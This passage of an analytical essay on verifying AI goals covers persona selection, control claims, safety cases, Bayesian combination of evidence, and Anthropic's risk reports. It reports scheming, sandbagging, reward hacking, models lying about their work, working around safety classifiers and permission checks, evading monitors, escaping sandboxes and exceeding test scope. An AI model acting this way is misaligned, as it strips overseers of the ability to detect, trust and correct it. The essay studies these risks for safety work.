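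Chance can matter a great deal. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to models that matched in testing but differed in use, although only the random seed had changed. In a recent example from Golechha and colleagues, one model framed its colleague much more often than its twin did.

If goals vary in this way, even a perfectly measured prior gives developers only the frequency of each goal across training runs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs produce a bad goal, they would need about 300 runs with no bad goals, and a way to recognize a bad goal in each resulting model. If the true rate were 1%, they still couldn't tell whether the model they were about to release had a bad goal.

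### Human characters as a prior

An assistant starts as a language model that has learned to predict human text, which requires modeling the people and fictional characters in it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that later training mostly selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whereas the arguments about schemers mostly treat training as picking a goal from a huge space of possible goals. Their proposal rests on an inductive bias toward reuse. It should be easier for training to adapt an existing character than to build a new agent, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers instead of starting again each time.

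In its simplest form, the theory is another use of Bayes' rule. Each training example multiplies the odds of character A against character B by

P(response | prompt, A) ÷ P(response | prompt, B)

Suppose a malicious programmer is 50 times as likely as a conscientious one to put a security flaw in code when nobody asked for it. If the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 10,000, three such examples raise them to 12.5 to 1. If the user asks for flawed code, both programmers would write it and the odds don't change. This would explain why training on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned, and why inoculation prompts, which ask for the flawed code, can prevent it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah think that treating all fine-tuning as an update of this kind goes somewhat too far.

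They cite several other results in support. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on descriptions of Pangolin, an assistant that answers in German, without showing it any German answers. When they told the model to be Pangolin, it answered in German. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled how misaligned the model became after narrow training, and the same feature was active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Lu and colleagues found that a direction in models' activations that marks the Assistant's character existed before the models were trained as assistants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah warn that this kind of evidence may be one-sided, because researchers may find it easier to interpret the parts of a network that come from human text.

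If the theory is right, an arbitrary long-term goal is much less likely than the counting argument implies. But human text is full of flatterers as well as people who sincerely want to help, so the theory can't settle whether a model seeks users' approval or what they want. It doesn't rule out schemers either. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model went on to name making paperclips as the goal. Later training is unlikely to have rewarded that goal. The model probably got it from writing about dangerous AI, where it is a stock example.

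Developers may be able to change this prior. Tice and colleagues found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the original training text led to better-behaved assistants, while adding descriptions of malicious ones had the opposite effect.

It is less clear how much of an assistant's behavior comes from its character. Networks that start from random weights can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples, so training can create goal-directed behavior that doesn't come from a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah also describe a possible "router" that switches between characters to keep users engaged. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though no single character wanted it. A router that selected for approval would be hard to discover by studying the Assistant's character.

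One of their experiments doesn't fit the theory well. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model likes and a harmful one, and let it continue the message. In 88% of cases it wrote the result that led to the task it likes, and in 1% it wrote the other result. Before its training as an assistant, the model typically gave each result about the same probability. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

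A commenter on *The persona selection model* suggests that extensive reinforcement learning distorts the existing character instead of switching to another one. The result might be a character that no human text describes, such as a helper who gradually starts to care about scores. Marks, Lindsey and Olah wrote in February 2026 that their theory hadn't become noticeably worse at predicting behavior during 2025, when such training grew substantially. They still consider it plausible that the theory will become much less useful.

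### Which of two rewarded goals do networks learn?

Experiments with small networks show how much the answer depends on the details. Hubinger's example of inductive bias is a network that learns to tell blue figures of one shape from red figures of another. When the colors are swapped, the network classifies the figures by color. Brown and Young found that their agents relied more on shape, which they attribute to the type of network they used. Someone who had studied only one of these cases would have guessed wrong about the other.

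An AI system can also learn a wrong goal that training never directly rewarded. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained simulated mice to find cheese that was usually in a corner or on a dish. They then scored the mice on how well they reached the corner or the dish, a measure they had not used in training. The results suggest that mice that failed to get cheese placed elsewhere were still competently pursuing the corner or the dish.

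A language model may learn parts of both goals. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes multiple-choice training that rewarded correct answers, but in which the reward was also linked to the position of those answers. A model could therefore learn to find the right answer or to pick a particular letter. After training, a model could write reasoning that supported the right answer but still pick the rewarded letter. Testers who read only the reasoning would have inferred the wrong goal.

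Research on emergent misalignment provides the clearest measurement of how training favors one solution over another. Training on harmful answers about one subject could teach a model to give bad answers on that subject only, or to behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) shows that models can learn either solution, and that the general one is more stable and more efficient. Experts surveyed in advance did not predict that models would become broadly misaligned.

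*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the general solution fitted the training data better, even after allowing for the size of the change to the weights. It also held up better when the weights were disturbed. To get the narrow solution, the researchers had to add a penalty that discouraged wider changes, and when they removed the penalty and continued training, the model went back to the general solution. This comes close to measuring simplicity for the network itself, where a solution is simpler if the weights have to change less to reach it. A model that has read a great deal about bad characters apparently needs a smaller change to become bad in general than to become bad about only one subject.

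In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to try to reach other solutions. They found no strong examples of models that fitted the training data equally well but were better aligned, which suggests that the result of this kind of training doesn't depend much on the path it takes. They could also use a model's activations on particular questions before the narrow training to predict how badly it would answer them afterwards. Much of the prior was therefore already in the model and measurable before that training.

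### From goals that tests can separate to goals they can't

Belrose and Pope think people worry too much about which goal a system has when its behavior fits several. A frog snaps at flies, which are also small black dots, and it could evolve to do this without there being an answer to which of the two it was aiming at. They say training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This is reasonable for the frog, but less reassuring for an assistant that may one day have a real chance to take control of its ratings, if it never had a similar chance in training.

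Researchers measured the biases described here by testing trained models in situations where the goals led to different behavior. Applying these findings to goals that no feasible test can separate requires assuming that the same biases hold there. There is some reason to assume this, because training does not depend on which tests people can run later. If general solutions are easier to learn than narrow ones, that should be true whether or not anyone can check the result.

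The measured preference for general solutions helps most against goals with arbitrary exceptions, such as "Do what users want, except on one day in 2031", because the exception needs extra machinery that training never rewarded. But seeking approval is a general goal, just as helpfulness is, and taking control of the ratings follows from it naturally. The preference therefore gives no grounds for choosing between the two.

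A bias measured in weak models could stop being a good guide just when models become able to scheme. In a weak model, many wrong goals lead to lower reward, so training can select against them. A stronger model with the same goals might behave well for now to serve them later, and training would then no longer select against them.

Researchers can test part of this by fitting a rule to weaker models and checking its predictions on stronger ones, much as Brown and Young went from one stage of training to two. They could also plant pairs of goals that are increasingly hard to separate and see where the predictions begin to fail. For the assistant, they could measure how often similar training produces models that put approval ahead of a user's interests when the two conflict in a contract or code. But even if every model they can test puts the user's interests first, they still have to assume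 that a model would do the same when it could gain control of the ratings.

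## What can be secured while the goal stays unknown?

Developers may not need to know whether the assistant would try to take control of its ratings if they can show that any attempt would fail. Control measures such as monitoring, restricted access and human review can help show this, but they give no information about the system's goals.

### Certifying a goal and bounding harm

Let P(g) be the probability that the system has candidate goal g, and P(harm | g, C) the probability that it causes serious harm if it has that goal and safeguards C are in place. Then

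P(harm) = Σ P(g) × P(harm | g, C)

where the sum runs over all the candidate goals. To certify a good goal, researchers have to show that the dangerous goals together have a tiny probability. A control claim does without these probabilities. The sum is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the largest of the values that go into it:

P(harm) ≤ the largest P(harm | g, C) for any g

If the safeguards keep that value low, the limit holds for every goal in an indistinguishability set, so it doesn't matter that tests can't tell those goals apart.

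A detective looks for means, motive and opportunity. Certifying an AI system's goal would rule out a motive, while a control claim leaves the motive open and depends on removing the means or the opportunity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, applied these terms to agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which summarizes the assessment, agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment, in which they would run without their developer's permission.

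Developers can also combine the two claims. They may do so in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a stated setting over a stated period. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability. If only a system with a bad goal would cause a catastrophe, the quality of the safeguards determines how sure the developer must be about the goal:

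| Chance that a system with a bad goal causes a catastrophe | Highest acceptable probability of a bad goal |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 100% (useless safeguards) | 0.1% |

The developer needs no evidence about the goal with the best safeguards in the table, but needs very strong evidence with safeguards that fail 20% of the time. In the earlier example, repeated clean audits could not lower the probability of a bad objective below about 2%, which is four times the table's limit for those safeguards.

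### Four kinds of safety argument

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four kinds, which they illustrate by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond.

| Argument | Claim about the AI system | Why the diamond is safe | Does it need a claim about goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | It couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The robber is an infant | No |
| Control | It couldn't cause one with these safeguards in place | The robber is in jail | Not about the system under control |
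| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but won't | The robber doesn't steal | Yes, or about some equally dependable property |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges it safe | The head of the security service says so | Yes, about the adviser |

A developer can argue that a system is trustworthy without claiming that it has a particular goal. The argument might be that the system always obeys certain rules, that it is truthful, or that it has no tendency to pursue goals at all. But the property has to persist in deployment, including in situations that no test covered, so the developer needs the same kind of bridge assumption as before. Clymer and colleagues list as one danger a system they call a sycophant, which seeks good evaluations and behaves well only as long as those evaluations are reliable. The approval-seeking assistant is a sycophant in this sense.

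They expected developers to move through the four arguments in the table's order as AI systems became more powerful, and thought trustworthiness arguments for advanced systems would probably need fundamental advances in research. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) applies the first three arguments to the risk of an AI system manipulating people, and also treats trustworthiness as the argument left when inability and control have failed. Companies' own risk reports have followed this order less closely, using evidence about goals, abilities and safeguards together.

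### What a control claim takes for granted

A control claim covers only the harms listed in it. For example, a limit on the chance that the assistant takes over the rating system does not limit how many misleading contract summaries the assistant writes.

For the listed harms, developers have to show what the system can't do. In the procedure that Clymer and colleagues describe, a red team (people who play the attacker) works out how the system might get around the safeguards. Trying these strategies for real could be dangerous, so the team designs safer tasks that the system should be able to do if it could carry them out. If the system fails at these tasks even after training on demonstrations of how to do them, the developer concludes that it lacks the ability. This takes for granted that:

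- the tasks really are easier than the attacks they represent
- training brought out everything the system can do
- the system won't gain the ability during deployment, for instance by learning from its users
- the red team is about as good as the system at finding strategies

The system's goal matters again here, since a schemer might fail on purpose. Training on demonstrations should make that harder, but Clymer and colleagues say that researchers don't yet understand well when this training works. They recommend leaving a margin of safety by showing that the system also fails at much easier versions of the tasks.

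The safeguards also need evidence that they work. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators separately check whether a company's monitors cover every internal use of its models, whether they would detect an agent running without permission, and whether there is reason to trust them. Trust is a problem because developers often build the monitors from their own internal models. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, the developer may assume the worst about the agent but must argue that the model monitoring it is trustworthy. If the two models are closely related, the developer avoids the question of the agent's goal but relies on an answer to nearly the same question about the monitor's.

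People also have to check that safeguards are running, because testing how well a filter works won't reveal that someone has left it off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse of this kind, although those filters protect against human misuse and not against a model's own goals. After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a model check every message people had sent in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic now considered it more likely that it had similar problems it didn't know about.

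### How companies state the claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 assesses the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In sabotage, a model uses its access to an organization's systems to tamper with them, or with the organization's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The report considers eight ways this could happen, including doing deliberately poor work on safety research and corrupting the data that will train future models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's first report on this risk, written as practice for obligations that its safety policy might later impose.

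Anthropic cites evidence of three kinds:

- **Goals:** its experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the results of alignment tests.
- **Abilities:** the model's limited reliability on long software tasks, its limited ability to reason without writing the reasoning down, and tests of whether it could undermine the alignment assessment.
- **Safeguards:** security, monitoring, and limits on how far a complicated plan could spread from one copy of the model to another.

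A developer who could fully support a control claim wouldn't need evidence about the model's goals, but Anthropic still depends heavily on that evidence. In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, the company argues that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely". If a model did have it, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that catastrophic harm would be mitigated. It mostly rates mitigation as "likely" for misalignment that it already knows of or that appears only in some contexts. The safeguards are therefore weakest in the case that matters most here, a bad goal that affects everything the model does and that no test has revealed, and most of the reassurance about that case comes from evidence that the model has no such goal.

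Outside reviewers of such arguments have had varying levels of access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, Anthropic provided an unredacted report and other materials. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly but could use more analysis in places. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the August report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. A reviewer with only the report can find a bad inference but can't check whether a monitor works. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication, although it made no redactions.

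METR also tested the monitors more directly. According to its *June 2026 progress report*, one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still judged that defeating them would be very hard for current models, because a model has to do much of its planning in writing. Monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

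### Why the claim expires

A control claim compares a system's abilities with a set of safeguards, so it can become false even if the system's goal stays the same. METR noted in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic extended its conclusion to future models only within a stated scope.

Clymer and colleagues think the claim could fail in two ways as models improve. The system might learn to get past even the best practical safeguards, or the red team might no longer be able to show that it would have thought of everything the system could. The red team has some lasting advantages. It has inside knowledge of the safeguards, can try one strategy after another, and can use AI systems to help. A system that produces superhuman work also may not be able to devote enough computing power to evasion to outdo the team. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned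 AI* gives a more pessimistic forecast, that control claims about manipulation will become difficult to justify once a system's abilities are comparable to those of human experts.

More capable models also get more freedom. In its February report, Anthropic considers two extremes. If models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything they did, sabotage with a large effect would be very unlikely. If models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, such sabotage would be "highly plausible", and its likelihood would depend partly on the models' goals. So a company that gives a model more responsibility because of a reassuring assessment may undermine the assumptions behind that assessment.

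Anthropic's rating of this risk has risen in less than a year:

| Report | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor, Model 2 | Low |

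In the April report, Anthropic also admitted to errors that it didn't consider a significant risk at the time, but that showed its work wasn't rigorous enough for more capable models. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic attributed the August increase in its rating to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The ratings combine evidence about goals, abilities and safeguards, so we can't tell from them how much the safeguards alone have weakened.

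### Models are becoming harder to monitor

METR's judgment about Anthropic's monitors depends on models putting their plans into words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from groups including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called this a unique opportunity for safety but warned that it might be fragile. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how oversight of AI systems was likely to change. AISI has since measured some of these changes in new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

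The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

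In another experiment, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model that AISI identifies only by a code name reached 32%. AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. The 45% excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complicated actions.

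In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 also considered whether it was being evaluated. The 43% from Anthropic's audits that cheema discusses is a narrower measure, so the two figures are not comparable. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But it has seen no sign that these trends will reverse on their own.

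### A substitute for knowing the goal, or a delay?

The case for focusing on control is strongest when no feasible environment separates the candidate goals. Even then, a red team can try to get past the safeguards around the assistant's rating system. Developers still have to assume that what the red team could do indicates what the system could do, but they can check part of that assumption by measuring abilities. Clymer and colleagues thought a good control argument could by itself reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They rated arguments that a system isn't a schemer only moderately, because it is hard to know whether such an argument has considered every other cause of failure. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also treats oversight as more important because "Alignment is not solved".

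The argument against relying on control is that it works best on harms that someone would notice. Suppose a company asks its models to help find out what goals models have, and they deliberately do the work slightly worse than they could. No single action is suspicious enough for a monitor to block, and the company learns less about goals in the time control was supposed to provide. An assistant that seeks approval could cause the same problem without planning to, by giving researchers results that look convincing.

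AISI's findings favor the view that control postpones the need to know a system's goal, and Anthropic's August report suggests that developers already need to know it to some extent. The delay is still valuable, because a developer whose safeguards stop 99% of attempts needs far less certainty about the goal than one whose safeguards stop 80%. But if safeguards weaken faster than knowledge of goals improves, a developer who wants to keep the risk at 0.1% will have to give the system less access or not deploy it.

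## Does partial evidence from several sources add up to a certificate?

A developer with weak safeguards needs to be very sure of a system's goal. Behavioral tests, readings of the system's internals and arguments from its training each provide some evidence, but no single method is enough. Companies already combine them, so it matters how much confidence the combination justifies.

### How strong the evidence has to be

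In Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, Buck Shlegeris sets a numerical standard. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a newly trained model is a schemer. The developer wants a procedure that blocks 95% of schemers and only 10% of other models. Among 1,000 models, it would give these results:

| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 schemers | 190 | 10 |
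| 800 other models | 80 | 720 |

A schemer passes with probability 0.05 and any other model with probability 0.9, so passing gives a Bayes factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18 against scheming. Passing lowers the odds that the model is a schemer from 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 to 0.25 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.014. Out of 1,000 models, 730 pass, and 10 of those (about 1.4%) are schemers. Shlegeris rounds the Bayes factor to 20 and puts the risk at 1%, which is the share of all 1,000 models that are schemers and pass.

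This standard isn't extreme. To keep the chance of a catastrophe below 0.1%, as in the earlier example, a developer facing a 1.4% chance of a schemer would still need safeguards that stop a schemer about 93% of the time.

Shlegeris doubts that behavioral red-teaming can meet the standard. In this method, developers search hard for inputs on which a model does something very bad, and release the model if they find nothing alarming. Shlegeris thinks this might provide a Bayes factor of 2, which would lower the 20% to about 11%, but thinks a factor of 10 would be really hard to reach. Even a method that is right 90% of the time, for schemers and other models alike, has a factor of only 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so a single plausible way for the method to go wrong can be enough to miss the standard.

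The results would also be hard to interpret. To calculate a Bayes factor, developers need to know how often a model that isn't scheming would produce the same result, and nobody knows how much suspicious behavior such a model would show. Developers who find nothing may not have searched hard enough, while those who find something terrible may have searched so hard that any model would have failed. They could run the same search on models trained to scheme, but would then have to be very confident that real schemers resemble those models.

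Developers would also find it hard to commit in advance to which results would block a release, so a company that wanted to release its model could choose the most convenient interpretation of an ambiguous result. Shlegeris's doubt applies only to clean results, since red-teaming could still provide very strong evidence that a model is a schemer.

### Combining weaker evidence

If no source of evidence has a Bayes factor of 18, several weaker ones might reach it together. Suppose tests, internal readings and an argument from training each have a factor of 3 against scheming. If their errors are independent, the factors multiply:

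odds of a schemer = 0.25 ÷ (3 × 3 × 3) ≈ 0.009

The chance of a schemer falls to about 0.9%, which is better than the standard. But if every schemer that gets past one source also gets past the other two, the second and third sources add no evidence. The odds are then 0.25 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.083, and the chance is about 7.7%.

The general rule is to calculate each factor only among models that have passed the earlier checks. For example, a probe may catch two-thirds of all schemers but far fewer of those that behave perfectly in tests. Once a model has passed those tests, only the lower rate applies.

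Real cases probably lie between the two extremes. Suppose each source misses a third of schemers and never gives a false alarm, so its factor is again 3. Suppose also that some schemers get past all three sources for one shared reason, and that the remaining misses are independent.

| Share of schemers that pass for the shared reason | Combined Bayes factor | Chance that a passed model is a schemer |
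|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 0.9% |
| 2.5% | 18 | 1.4% |
| 10% | 8.6 | 2.8% |
| 33% (every miss) | 3 | 7.7% |

To meet the standard, the developer would have to show that the shared reason applies to no more than about one schemer in 40. More sources with the same weakness wouldn't help much. If 10% of schemers can get past all of them, the combined factor stays below 10 however many sources the developer adds.

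### Why sources fail together

The three kinds of evidence have different weaknesses in principle. Tests fail when nobody can build the right situation. Internal readings fail when a tool detects a topic instead of a motive. Arguments from training fail when networks tend to learn different solutions from the ones researchers expect. These failures have no obvious reason to coincide, but in practice the methods depend on each other.

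Readings of a model's internal states often come from the same tests as the behavioral evidence. For its audits of Mythos 5.2, as cheema explains, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each test transcript. A judge then scored from 1 to 10 how strongly an internal state appeared, with 6 or more meaning that the readings connected it to a concrete choice. If an assistant wants control of its ratings but would take it only when it had a real chance, that goal may play no part in any of these transcripts, and then both its actions and its activations will look harmless. Readings can also repeat the tests' mistakes if researchers have validated them only against behavior.

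Arguments from training often start from how well earlier models, trained in much the same way, turned out. But developers mostly judged those models by testing them. If the tests missed a bad goal in the earlier models and miss it again in the new one, the training argument will seem to confirm the new test results, even though it relies on tests with the same flaw. Developers may also keep correcting what an audit finds until the model does well on it. The audit and the training record will then both look good, even if the corrections changed only the behavior the audit measures.

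The checks can also fail together if closely related models grade the tests, interpret the activations and monitor deployment, because anything those models all overlook will get past every check.

Developers can make the errors in different sources of evidence more independent. They could validate internal tools on planted goals that behavioral auditors failed to find, and take readings with those tools during real use as well as in tests. They could also hide some tests from the people who train the model, and use graders from another company. For claims about training, they could rely on experiments where researchers had another way to know which goal a model had learned.

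Researchers could also measure how much the methods' misses overlap. Suppose two methods each miss 50 of 100 planted goals. If their misses are independent, both should miss about 25 of the same goals. If they share 45 misses, the second method catches only five goals that the first missed. The result would hold only for goals like the planted ones, but it would be better than assuming independence.

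### Anthropic's rating of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and kept its rating of the risk from misalignment at "low". According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic based the rating on an updated version of the argument in its August *Risk Report*, which covered Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2.

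That argument divides misalignment into three types. Some is already known. Some is unknown, severe and pervasive, which means that it affects a broad range of inputs. The rest is unknown, severe and context-dependent, so it appears only under conditions narrow enough for training and tests to miss. Anthropic then breaks down the risk from each type:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

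In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity. It is true by definition, but it doesn't provide a way to measure the three quantities.

Anthropic draws on several kinds of evidence. Most of the evidence specific to Mythos 5.2 is in its system card, the document that reports a model's pre-release tests. The August report adds experience with earlier models and a general account of safeguards.

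| Kind of evidence | What Anthropic examined | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Automated audits, pilot use, sandbox escapes, honesty, tests by AISI | A pervasive problem would probably have shown up; known problems cause little catastrophic harm |
| Ability to evade oversight | Tests of evasive abilities and of control over written reasoning | The model is unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
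| Internals | White-box readings, including of test awareness | The behavioral results are reliable enough to use |
| Training | Reward hacking in training, experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause misalignment | Training is unlikely to have produced a pervasive problem |
| Safeguards | Monitoring, sandboxes, review of code changes, security of the weights | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm, or "somewhat likely" if the problem is unknown and pervasive |

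The internal evidence helps readers decide how far to trust the tests. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the model's immediate predecessor, the white-box analyses are in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment. This evidence is useful, but it isn't the separate measurement of a goal that the calculation with three sources assumed.

Anthropic combines partial evidence most explicitly when it argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments with adversarially designed training and the training processes behind the covered models each make it only "somewhat unlikely". None of these four reasons supports "very unlikely" on its own, so the argument requires them to be at least partly independent.

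These sources of evidence share the assumption that Anthropic's models lack strong covert capabilities, which Anthropic defines as the ability to intentionally undermine the methods people use to oversee a model. A model with strong covert capabilities could have a bad goal and still look good in the alignment assessment, and its predecessors could have done the same. Anthropic thinks such capabilities are unlikely because its models did poorly when they had to reason without writing, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions or misbehave selectively. Mowshowitz objects that these results come from evaluations, where a model with the capabilities might hide them, though he finds the evidence from natural language autoencoders somewhat reassuring. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if it were wrong about this.

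The assumption has become less secure since August. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing covert side tasks undetected. It took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. According to cheema, test awareness influenced a concrete choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. In AISI's pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes.

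Further results from peralice suggest how this could distort several behavioral tests at once. On a set of environments that tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Some of Fable 5.2's cases looked like grading errors at first, but on closer inspection the model had misdescribed its own solutions. It also exploited flaws in a programming task that nobody had built as a trap. peralice thinks Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. These tentative results suggest that a model can improve a great deal on one kind of test without a similar improvement in honesty elsewhere.

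Evidence from real use avoids part of this problem. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, and found no deliberate underperformance or long-term deception. These findings are reassuring only if the monitoring would have caught such behavior. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

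Anthropic makes some allowance for errors that could affect its whole argument. Taken at face value, its claims in August implied a very low risk, but it chose "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The adjustment is sensible, though Anthropic didn't calculate its size from a measurement of how often its methods fail together.

### What outside reviewers could check

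People outside a company may notice mistakes that its employees all make. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments, with mixed conclusions. In 2025, it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations wouldn't reveal. METR still considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. The second reason is much less reassuring for Mythos 5.2.

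METR found the evidence in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report generally clear, but it was more critical of a different argument about the same model. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers, who had access to non-public materials, found that Anthropic's Risk Report did not adequately support this conclusion. An outside reviewer with good access may therefore refuse to endorse a company's argument, which makes its agreement in other cases stronger evidence.

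The rating of Mythos 5.2 depends on the August argument about misalignment. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

For Mythos 5.2 itself, METR contributed a report on the model's capabilities, and AISI tested its behavior before release. Such tests provide new evidence, but the people who run them don't necessarily check whether all the evidence together supports a rating of "low". Mowshowitz (2026) did consider that question in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, using the published card, and tentatively agreed with the rating. He also thinks Anthropic ultimately makes such judgments by gathering a lot of data and going by its overall impression.

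Outside testing can also reveal behavior that a company's own assessment didn't lead it to expect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published its August report. It released its analysis in October, alongside an independent one.

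Anthropic also asks Claude to review its assessments. In its review of the August report, Claude raised the concern that training may have made the alignment assessment look better than it should. Mowshowitz also considers this a serious problem. Claude can therefore find real weaknesses in an argument about itself. But its approval would be weak evidence, because a model with a bad goal could have a reason to approve.

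### Confidence, and the assumptions behind it

Layers of evidence don't have to be fully independent to be useful. In the earlier example, three weak sources lowered the chance of a schemer from 20% to 2.8%, even though one schemer in ten could get past them all. One source can also correct another. If internal readings suggest that a model knows it is being tested, developers have reason not to take its good behavior in tests at face value. A bad goal that affected most of what Mythos 5.2 did would have to go unnoticed in audits, internal readings, training and pilot use. Mowshowitz criticizes many of Anthropic's arguments but agrees that people would probably know about misalignment that pervasive.

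The layers are much weaker against a goal that affects behavior only when the model has a real opportunity. Mowshowitz notes that the "context" in context-dependent misalignment could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it has a lot to gain. Tests can't recreate that situation, readings taken during tests may find nothing active, and training never rewarded or punished what the model would do there. Each source may then have a Bayes factor close to 1, in which case their product is also close to 1. Anthropic is less confident about context-dependent misalignment than about the pervasive kind, and its report lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

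For such a goal, the rating depends on bridge assumptions that link the evidence to deployment:

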